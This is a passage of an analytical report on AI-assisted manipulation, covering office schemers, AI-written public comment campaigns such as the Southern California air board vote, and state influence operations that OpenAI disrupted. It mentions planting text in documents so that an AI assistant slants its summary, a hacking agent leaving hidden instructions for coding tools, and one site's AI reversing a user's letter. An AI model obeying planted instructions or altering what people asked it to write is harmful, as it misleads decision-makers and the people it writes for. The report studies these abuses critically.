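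These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The stakes were also a few cents, and nobody had to face the person they had cheated. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game about a shared danger, where handing decisions to artificial agents made people more cooperative.

The finding about obedience matters more for an office than the finding about requests. If Ruth tells a junior analyst to leave out the satisfied customers, the analyst may refuse, or mention it to Tom at lunch. Large deceptions at work usually need several people's help, and any of them could refuse or expose the scheme. A department head who uses an AI that complies avoids that risk, as does a leader who replaces a whole staff with loyal AI.

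### Who controls the summary?

Helen increasingly reads an AI assistant's summary instead of the thirty-page briefing, so someone who can influence the summary no longer has to persuade her. Ruth could choose which files the assistant sees, write its standing instructions if her department runs it, or plant text in a document that it will read. The hacking agent used a similar trick when it left hidden instructions for other people's coding tools.

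Helen would struggle to catch a slanted summary, because she reads it instead of the original. Shoppers in the e-book experiment also rarely spotted a chatbot's hidden promotion. But they had no colleague arguing for another book, whereas Tom can raise his recovery plan at the meeting if the summary omits it.

There seems to be no field study of anyone slanting an AI summary to win a decision at work, and no good estimate of how often it happens. The nearest test, *Killer Apps* (Feldman, Dant and Foulds, 2024), examined whether a language model could alter emails to confuse an organisation without attracting attention. It was inspired by a Second World War manual in which American intelligence encouraged people in enemy territory to obstruct their workplaces through small acts of incompetence.

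Feldman and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a real email from the energy company Enron about a power plant's permit. The rewrite moved the plant from Lincoln to Washington, shifted a date by a month, changed a contractor's name and added two requests for documents. They argue that staff would take the extra paperwork for ordinary bureaucracy, but they didn't test whether the email would fool anyone. An engineer who has worked at the Lincoln plant would surely notice the new location, though perhaps not the added requests. The researchers also knew of no case in which someone had deliberately used AI in this way.

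### A fictional firm, checked step by step

*Organizational Lobotomy*, a short story in *Communications of the ACM*, follows Ujao, a company that predicts world events. After Ujao becomes famous, someone leaks its internal messages. Austin, one of the two founders, grows paranoid, dismisses people he no longer trusts and listens to new advisers, who help to push out his co-founder, Neema. The company's predictions get worse. A reporter later tells Neema that an AI program hidden in the company's servers may have altered and invented emails and chats to exploit the leaders' weaknesses. The security staff missed it because they were looking for stolen data.

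| Step in the story | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A program hides in the firm's servers | Feldman and colleagues cite Chinese hackers who planted malicious code in American computers | A known case where the aim was to manipulate staff |
| It alters and invents messages | GPT-4 rewrote an email plausibly; a cloned voice reportedly fooled a bank chairman | A test of whether staff believe false messages from close colleagues for months |
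| It exploits a leader's weaknesses | Assistants that knew users' personality scores steered them towards harmful options | Any test on executives, or with real consequences |
| The leader turns on loyal staff | The Stasi created lasting mistrust among friends with false signals | Any case in which AI did this |
| The firm's work collapses | None specific to AI | A way to tell sabotage from ordinary bad management |

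The weakest part of the story is how long the deception has to last. The thieves who stole from Arup only had to fool an employee until the transfers were made, so it didn't matter that the employee later rang head office. Ujao's attacker has to keep two founders who work together from comparing what each supposedly wrote. Feldman and colleagues suggest that software could store both versions of an email and show each person the one they expect, but the deception would fail if Neema asked Austin over coffee why he had been so rude. The Stasi's trick in Jena lasted because its targets were in separate cells. Founders who work remotely and speak mainly by chat would be easier to deceive than founders who share an office.

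The steps also depend on one another. If each of the five had an even chance of working once the previous one had worked, the whole plan would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). It would still be worth trying for an attacker who could target many firms cheaply. A firm could also suffer badly without collapsing, for example if its founder dismissed three good people over a forged message.

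The table's last row raises a different problem, because sudden fame, leaks and an overworked founder can ruin a company without an attack. Investigators will struggle to detect an attack that looks like ordinary dysfunction, but they also can't treat a company's failure as evidence of one. They would need the altered messages to determine whether an attack took place.

### What works against the schemer

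Tom can consult a chatbot too. He can paste in Ruth's briefing and ask which facts are missing, or ask how to answer a rumour without spreading it. Helen could use one to test her reasoning before she cancels the project. Researchers quoted in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* argue that AI can strengthen managers' judgement if they use it to challenge their assumptions and put in the effort themselves.

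Equal access to chatbots doesn't make the contest equal, because Ruth knows there is one and Tom may find out only when he loses. His chatbot will also have only his side of the story. If flattery does make people less willing to apologise, giving them both a chatbot could leave each certain of having been wronged and prolong the fight.

Written records are a more solid protection. Ruth's chat with a friend over a drink would have left none, but the Krafton chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT became exhibits at the trial, and he could not deny the plan once the court had read them. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that such exchanges may not be confidential in the way a client's talks with a lawyer are. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

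But chat records can expose a scheme only if somebody is able to demand them. In the Krafton case, $250 million was in dispute, which made it worth paying lawyers to get the records. Few office quarrels reach a court, and an employer can't easily search an account that belongs to the employee. According to a security company's figures cited by Axios, 65% of employees who use ChatGPT rely on its free version. We also hear only about schemers whose records came out, so we can't infer much from one failure about how often private advice works.

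The remaining protection is that colleagues know each other, so Helen can compare a persuasive email with how Ruth behaved the last time a project went wrong. But working with someone for years doesn't reliably expose a manipulator. In the meta-analysis that Dolan reports, long-serving Machiavellian leaders tended to come across as more ethical, possibly because they had reshaped their organisation's norms or because the people who objected had left.

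## Can AI-written messages sway a public body's decision?

Members of a public board have never met most of the people who write to them, so they usually can't compare a persuasive email with what they know of the sender. They may instead judge public feeling by how many letters arrive and how sincere they look, and software makes both easier to fake. A vote on air pollution in Southern California has become the main test case, partly because much about it is still disputed.

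### The vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. The rules would have set targets for electric models, starting at 30% of sales in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, they would not have banned gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

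Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the emails to CiviClick through public records, which district staff confirmed. CiviClick is a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

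Klink had already claimed credit in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, a magazine for political consultants. He said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. When the district amended the rules halfway through, CiviClick ran the campaign again and, according to Klink, produced three times as many emails as before.

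The article is an advertisement, and both men gain from seeming effective. Klink also wrongly describes one of the rules as covering air conditioners. Clevinger says the campaign won by one vote, but if one of the seven opponents had changed sides, the result would have been a tie.

### What nobody has established

The 20,000 emails were sent through a company that sells AI tools, but it is unclear how much of the text AI wrote, if any. After the Los Angeles Times published its story, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although other clients were using the company's AI tool to write theirs. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the emails came about. Environmental campaigners doubt his denial, but the district has not concluded that AI wrote the emails.

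It is also unclear how many of the named senders agreed to write. The district contacted 172 of them, according to Takemura, or roughly 175, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied. Two confirmed they had sent an email, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten.

Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air regulator, wrote in an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times that "a majority of respondents" had denied sending the comments. That is true of the five people who replied, but a reader could easily take it to mean most of the 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample of all the named senders, their answers would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of senders not having known about the comments. The sample probably wasn't random, because people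 whose names were misused may be more likely to answer.

One of the emails thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weaker evidence of forgery than it may seem, because a platform could send emails from one address for people who had agreed to it. The district says it can't reach a definite conclusion about the whole batch. According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), state lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules.

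The emails' effect on the vote is the hardest thing to establish. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Janet Nguyen, a board member who opposed the rules, said that they would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. Opponents who wrote to the district made the same argument. One email in South Coast AQMD (2025), the district's published record of comments, put the cost of new electric appliances and wiring at more than $30,000 per home, though nothing shows whether it came through CiviClick. We would expect Nguyen to give this reason whether the emails had persuaded her or she had always thought the rules too expensive.

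The gas company and its allies had also encouraged mayors to testify and pass local resolutions, and Klink counts almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Lobbying had weakened the rules before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. The original version would have cut nitrogen oxides by 10 tons a day, and the version that reached the board by 6. Showing that the emails decided the vote would require evidence that one or two of the seven board members who opposed the rules would have voted the other way without them.

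### Similar campaigns elsewhere

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to email members of the regional air board. The Sierra Club (2026) says that a watchdog obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request, and that the *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least 10 that the named senders had not agreed to. This is better evidence of misused names than the five replies in Southern California, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the emails.

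CiviClick also worked on a gas pipeline campaign in Forsyth County, North Carolina. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes how the seven county commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails, one of them from an address that began with "sexdemon". Two commissioners replied to their constituents, who said they had not sent the emails. One commissioner thought the campaign had damaged the pipeline company's standing.

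The company's account of consent was vague. According to Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025), an employee told the board that the senders had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure. He did not confirm that each of them had agreed to the message sent under their name. This may explain some of the denials in other places. The campaign and a person who denied writing to the county could both be telling the truth if that person had once ticked a box in favour of cheap energy.

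Officials in Ohio have received comments against renewable energy under the names of people who had not authorised them or did not exist. Clean energy advocates complain that regulators there have done little about these comments, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). How much AI was involved is unknown.

In a more recent case, AI clearly did the writing. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, urging them to write to the state's attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery. An archival film producer who opposed the deal tried the group's website, typing 14 words that thanked the attorney general and asked him to block the merger. As she recounts in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the website's AI then drafted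 a letter in her name asking him to drop his opposition. The letter included a memory of struggling to find work, which she had never mentioned.

The letter would have gone out only if she had pressed "send", so an attentive user would have caught the reversal, but someone who skimmed the draft might have missed it. The group's spokesman later admitted that she had found "something that should not have happened", according to The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, and the group closed the survey. Nobody has published evidence of how many other people's letters the AI altered. Asking people whether they sent a letter isn't always enough, because someone who pressed "send" would say yes even if the AI had invented the hardship in it.

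### Fake comments before language models

Public bodies were receiving fake comments before people used AI to write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received about 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) describes how public relations firms working for the broadband industry submitted comments in the names of real people, dead people and people who never existed. New York's attorney general also traced about 7.7 million fake comments supporting the rules to one college student, who used ordinary automation.

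The FCC went ahead with the repeal, but its chairman had proposed it before anyone commented, so the fake comments at most made the decision easier to defend. Something similar may have happened at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks. According to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018), the office knew about fake letters in favour of a merger between two banks, approved the merger anyway and cited public support for it. Officials who already favour a decision can use fake support for it and have little reason to check where it came from.

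In late 2023, an apparent flood of automated responses failed to sway a British government consultation on plans to restrict tobacco and vaping. Officials concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) gives their reasons: the data did not fit the path a person takes through the online form, the answers repeated one another, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

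In a UK consultation on tobacco and vapes, all but two of the automated responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported them. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming everyone answered that question. Officials excluded the automated responses, and the ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025. Researchers at Edinburgh and Bath who studied the episode could not establish who organised it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026).

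The government described the programs only as automated, though both headlines call them "AI bots". Ticking the same box 90,000 times doesn't take a language model. The programs were easy to catch because they were crude. A better-funded campaign could have used a language model to word every answer differently and spread the submissions across many addresses.

### Can officials recognise a machine-written letter?

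The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They sent about 35,000 emails to roughly 7,200 American state legislators on six issues, including gun control and taxes. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote similar ones. The researchers compared how often legislators replied to each kind, assuming they would ignore emails they recognised as machine-written.

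There was no clear difference in reply rates between AI-written and human-written letters on three of the issues, and the AI letters received about two percentage points fewer replies on the other three. Legislators and their staff therefore treated the two kinds of letter almost alike. The experiment took place six years ago and used a much weaker model than today's.

A reply is a rough measure, though, because a busy office may send a standard reply to every letter, whether or not anyone believes the letter. The experiment also didn't test whether the letters changed a vote. Each legislator received only a few emails, whereas the commissioners in North Carolina became suspicious because they saw hundreds of nearly identical ones at once. One machine-written letter is probably harder to recognise than a thousand from the same source. If AI words each letter differently, officials won't see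 the repetition that gave the pipeline campaign away, though they may still notice the senders' addresses or the timing.

### What can a board learn from 20,000 letters?

Suppose a board member thinks there is a 20% chance that most residents oppose a rule. Then 20,000 letters arrive against it. How far she should change her mind depends on how much likelier the letters are if opposition is broad than if it isn't. In symbols,

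odds after = odds before × P(letters | broad opposition) / P(letters | no broad opposition)

where P(letters | broad opposition) is the chance of receiving that many letters if most residents do oppose the rule. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that most residents oppose a rule, then receives 20,000 letters against it. Assume that broad opposition would produce that many letters half the time. Without broad opposition, they would arrive only if someone paid for a campaign and it succeeded. If campaigns are slow and expensive, that might happen 1% of the time. The letters are then 50 times likelier under broad opposition, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 50:4, and she should be about 93% sure that most residents oppose the rule. If software makes campaigns cheap, the same letters might arrive 40% of the time without broad opposition.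 They are then only 1.25 times likelier under broad opposition, and she should be about 24% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show how much weaker the letters become as evidence when campaigns are cheap.

| Chance of 20,000 letters without broad opposition | How many times likelier the letters are with it | How sure she should be afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
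| 40% | 1.25 | 24% |

The number in the left-hand column depends on motive as well as cost. If nobody stands to gain much from a rule's defeat, a paid campaign is unlikely, and a large number of letters is still good evidence even when the software is cheap. The Southern California rules threatened a large gas company's business, so a board member there had more reason to suspect a campaign before reading any of the emails.

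Even genuine letters can be weak evidence of public opinion if a campaign has chosen whom to ask. By Clevinger's figures, CiviClick contacted more than 500,000 people and produced more than 20,000 emails. If every email was genuine, about 4% of the people on a list of advocates were willing to send one, or fewer if some people wrote in both rounds. It is hard to infer from this what 17 million residents thought.

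Worthless letters leave board members as uncertain as they were before, so discounting the letters gave the board no reason to assume that the public supported the rules. To find out, board members would need other evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen residents.

Some board members may also have been thinking about reelection. Several hold elected county office, as Klink pointed out in the sponsored article. To an elected official, 20,000 emails are a sign that an opponent has money and a list of names, and might use both at the next election. That inference is sound even if the official suspects that most of the emails are fake.

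### Too many honest letters

Public bodies can also struggle with AI-written messages when everyone is telling the truth. A person who would once have given up after a paragraph can now ask a chatbot for a complete complaint, objection or legal argument. Planning Magazine describes a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing developments and sends their comments to every project under review. Even if every objection is sincere, the planning office has to read them all.

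The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. According to its annual reports, it received about 1.3 million complaints in 2022, 1.7 million in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024. A team led by Weixin Liang at Stanford University estimated from word patterns that AI had helped to write roughly 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024.

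AI probably doesn't explain most of the rise in complaints between 2023 and 2024. If 18% of the complaints in 2024 had AI help, that would be a little under 600,000, which is well under half of the 1.5 million increase even if none of those people would otherwise have complained. The estimate also covers only complaints whose text the bureau published, and it doesn't distinguish people who complained because AI made it easy from people who would have complained without it.

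Comments on proposed federal rules show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted those on regulations.gov, the website where most US agencies collect them. The average rose from about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of the later period came before ChatGPT, and Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to a small number of proposals that attract very large organised responses, not to AI. Both used to handle public comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments that contain something useful.

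An official who spends five minutes on each of 20,000 letters needs nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to read them all. Software can help. British officials handling the vaping consultation used a program to group similar answers, and at least two people then reviewed each group to decide its theme. But sorting answers by their common words may miss a single answer that points out a real flaw in the proposal.

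### Does the number of comments matter at all?

Marcum and Paine point out that the main US law on federal rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Comments count for the substance of their arguments. One engineer who shows that a heater won't fit in a small flat should matter more than 10,000 people who dislike the rule, and a thousand copies of her letter should add nothing. If agencies follow this principle, a campaign gains very little by faking large numbers of comments.

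The principle protects less than it seems to, partly because it doesn't cover every public body. The federal act doesn't apply to the Southern California district, which is a regional agency with a voting board, or to Forsyth County's commissioners, who are local politicians. Even federal officials may use the numbers when it suits them, as the bank regulator did when it cited public support for a merger. The principle also makes overload harder to deal with. An agency can set aside 20,000 identical letters after reading one, but if AI has given each letter a different argument, someone has to check whether any of them is good.

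AI-assisted comments also have benefits. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, says online comments let officials hear from carers, shift workers and disabled people who can't easily attend a meeting. Chatbots can similarly help people comment if they write badly or don't speak the official language well. These people may have the most useful things to say about a rule that affects them, and companies have always been able to pay lawyers to make their case. But California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, who has proposed a bill on AI comments, says public bodies have relied on the effort of writing as a sign of how much people care. AI can reduce that effort to almost nothing.

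Suspicion of AI can also hurt people who wrote their own letters. When the European Commission consulted the public on taxing vaping products, critics claimed that bots had flooded the responses, and one suggested disregarding the results. According to an opinion article in The Critic, journalists at Clearing the Air, a website about reducing the harm from smoking, then analysed the published responses and found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. Both the website and the article were sympathetic to vapers, and a careful campaign could have used AI to vary its wording. But if officials treat every large response as fake, a company that wants to defeat a popular movement can accuse its supporters of being bots instead of inventing opponents.

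## What have covert influence campaigns achieved with AI?

The emails about gas heaters targeted one vote by one board. Governments and their contractors run longer campaigns to change how people in other countries see a war, an ally or an election. Researchers call these coordinated campaigns, which usually hide their origin, influence operations. AI companies now publish reports on the operations they catch using their products, so the public record is fuller than it is for workplace manipulation. Most of that record covers what the operators wrote and how far it spread, and there is much less evidence that anyone changed their mind.

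### How the Breakout Scale works

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an influence operation has succeeded, because they don't know what its operators wanted. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives an example from Houston. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, secretly organised two opposing rallies over an Islamic cultural centre. Its Facebook invitation to one side encouraged people to bring their guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters came, along with about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. The operators may have been pleased that anyone turned up, or disappointed that nobody fought.

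Audience figures don't settle the matter either. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts on Facebook. That number excludes other platforms and doesn't measure how many people noticed or believed the posts.

Nimmo therefore proposed measuring how far a message travels from where the operators planted it, which outsiders can observe. He calls it a breakout when the message reaches a new community.

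| Category | Where the message gets to | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before newspapers covered it |
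| 4 | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian website |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Senior Democratic Party staff resigned after Russian hackers' leaks in 2016 |

A rating describes an operation at one moment and can fall later. Hostile attention also counts towards it. When British tabloids attacked an anti-Muslim tweet from one of the agency's accounts in 2017, they introduced the account to a large new audience. Nimmo warns that a high rating doesn't prove that an operation had an effect, since a politician may repeat a planted message in a debate only for everyone to reject it.

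### Years of low scores

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the scale to rate the operations it disrupts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that OpenAI rated none of the first five, in May 2024, above Category 2. The operations mostly used AI to write social media posts and comments. Stoic, an Israeli marketing company, ran one of them, and its fake Instagram accounts had about 2,000 followers in total.

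Another operation, Stop News, used AI newsreaders in its videos. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across the operation's 50 YouTube videos, but found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. Stop News's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI had originally placed the operation in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships".

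In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese-linked accounts that tried to stir up anger about American data centres and spread a false story about leaked ChatGPT data. The company found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity and, as PC Gamer reported, rated the campaign Category 1.

### The International Burke Institute

Two months later OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted a more elaborate front called the International Burke Institute. Its website described the institute as a community of experts based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the site were copies of work published elsewhere. One of the copies, about migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an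 Australian professor of food science.

Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied being a partner. The institute published an unsigned statement that attacked the press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial.

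The famous names lent weight to the institute's own index of national "sovereignty", which rated Russia favourably and Western countries harshly. Ruth's "legal are not happy with this" borrowed authority in the same way on a smaller scale. A reader who would discount praise for Russia from a Russian official might take it more seriously from a research institute with a table of scores.

ChatGPT had a small part in the deception. The operators used it to write posts and replies, mostly in English, and told it to remove any linguistic trace of Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the website's articles, and the wording of one article revealed its origin. Germans call a government of the red, yellow and green parties a "traffic-light coalition", but the article called it the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that German and English writers would be unlikely to choose.

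The posts typically received few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category 3. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the accounts in Russia.

OpenAI and Brandt both think the infrastructure matters more than the audience, because operators could build on it later. They may be right, but this front was fragile, because any listed expert could expose it by searching for their own name.

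### Seven journalists who did not exist

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, its first report on campaigns that it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*). The report covers an Iranian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", and a Russian one, "Dark Clark".

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries including the United States. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write the emails offering them to editors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles "published or syndicated" in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles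 appeared more often after the two countries went to war.

One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described himself as an American freelance writer. Instagram's information page showed that his account was based in Iran, and X showed a connection through an app for West Asia. An editor who thought to check could have found both in a minute or two.

The operators fooled fewer editors than the number of articles suggests. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by KJZZ, names two of the outlets. On Daily Kos, an American political site, the fake author posted in a section where anyone can post without prior review by staff. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News. Its checks failed, and it says it is reviewing how it handles submissions.

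The same people also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports ratings of Category 4 for the articles and Category 2 for the comments. OpenAI thinks the operators may have been a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

### Dark Clark: a research centre and a letter to schools

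The Russian campaign took its name from "Mia Clark", an invented person who supposedly headed the Social Research Center. The centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used the Clark identity to hire, pay and direct local researchers, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

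The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently with no idea who employed them. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. It concluded that the Russians controlled the centre rather than merely watched it, because they had used ChatGPT to write internal reports about pay, hiring and dismissals. The Burke Institute's experts could disown it when asked, but Dark Clark's researchers would have truthfully confirmed that they worked for the centre and had written the articles.

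Most of the campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators claimed that they emailed schools in Peru, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Some Ukrainians admire him for leading a drive for independence, but many Poles hate him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools held the events and sent back photographs.

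The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI confirmed that the articles and the politician's response were real. However, in the published accounts, the evidence linking the fake emails to the school's event comes mainly from what the operators told their superiors.

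The campaign also used fake recordings. *OpenAI*, a summary of NBC News reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes one recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government officially denied this. In Ecuador, the operators circulated audio in which a Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

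OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the highest rating it has given, because it found evidence that the campaign had drawn public comment from politicians in several countries. The rating measures attention, and under Nimmo's rules even a hostile comment can carry a message to new people. An official who denies a rumour may therefore raise the rating of the campaign that started it.

The scale also fits the Peruvian episode badly. If a school held an event because of a forged email, that looks like the "concrete action" in Category 6, although by then the message had reached nobody except the school. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral and shows its limits with others. A forged instruction only has to convince one person, as when the cloned voice of a senior lawyer reportedly helped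 deceive the chairman of an Italian bank.

### Operators who exaggerate

Much of what outsiders know about Dark Clark comes from reports the operators wrote to impress their bosses. OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' claims and warns against taking the reports at face value. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. The Iranian operators also wrote internal reports, which seemed to inflate their results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

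An operator whose superiors are thousands of kilometres away, or a contractor who wants the client to renew, has an incentive to seem effective. CiviClick had a similar incentive when it boasted about the Southern California vote. A government's willingness to keep paying for such campaigns is therefore poor evidence that they work, because the government may be relying on the same inflated reports.

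These habits also help investigators. Dark Clark's operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that this helped get them caught.

OpenAI also says that AI made both groups more efficient and fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. It compared the research centre with a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. In 2020 Nimmo had already described an Iranian campaign that used invented journalists to approach people for interviews.

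### Why false institutions travelled further than false accounts

OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established outlets seemed to reach a wider audience than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Its ratings show the same pattern.

| Campaign | How it reached people | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns reported in May 2024 | Mostly social media posts and comments | 2 or lower |
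| Chinese-linked campaign on data centres | Networks of fake accounts | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a fake institute | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Invented journalists in real outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | A fake research centre, false officials and planted stories | 5 |

Part of this pattern comes from how the scale is defined. A story that gets into mainstream media counts as Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a fake account with a million devoted followers on one platform can't rank above Category 2. According to 24 Chasa, the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. There are also only a few cases, and OpenAI rated all of them. It can see only the operators who chose ChatGPT, so a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in the table.

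The pattern makes sense even without the ratings. A new account has to win the attention of strangers who have no reason to trust it. An article in an existing outlet starts with that outlet's readers, who assume that an editor has looked at it. An email that seems to come from the education authority reaches a head teacher who is used to following such instructions. With the article and the email, the operator has to deceive one gatekeeper, and the message then reaches people who are used to trusting that gatekeeper.

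This also limits what cheap text can do for a campaign. The highest-rated operation paid salaries. AI can write a thousand comments for almost nothing, but the early campaigns already had plenty of comments and lacked readers. The Iranian case is better evidence that AI can also help campaigns get published. Linvill thinks AI gave the operators English that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

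### What the European count measures

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, draws its cases from a wider range of sources than one company's users. It recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). AI played some part in 147 of them, or 27%, up from 41 the year before.

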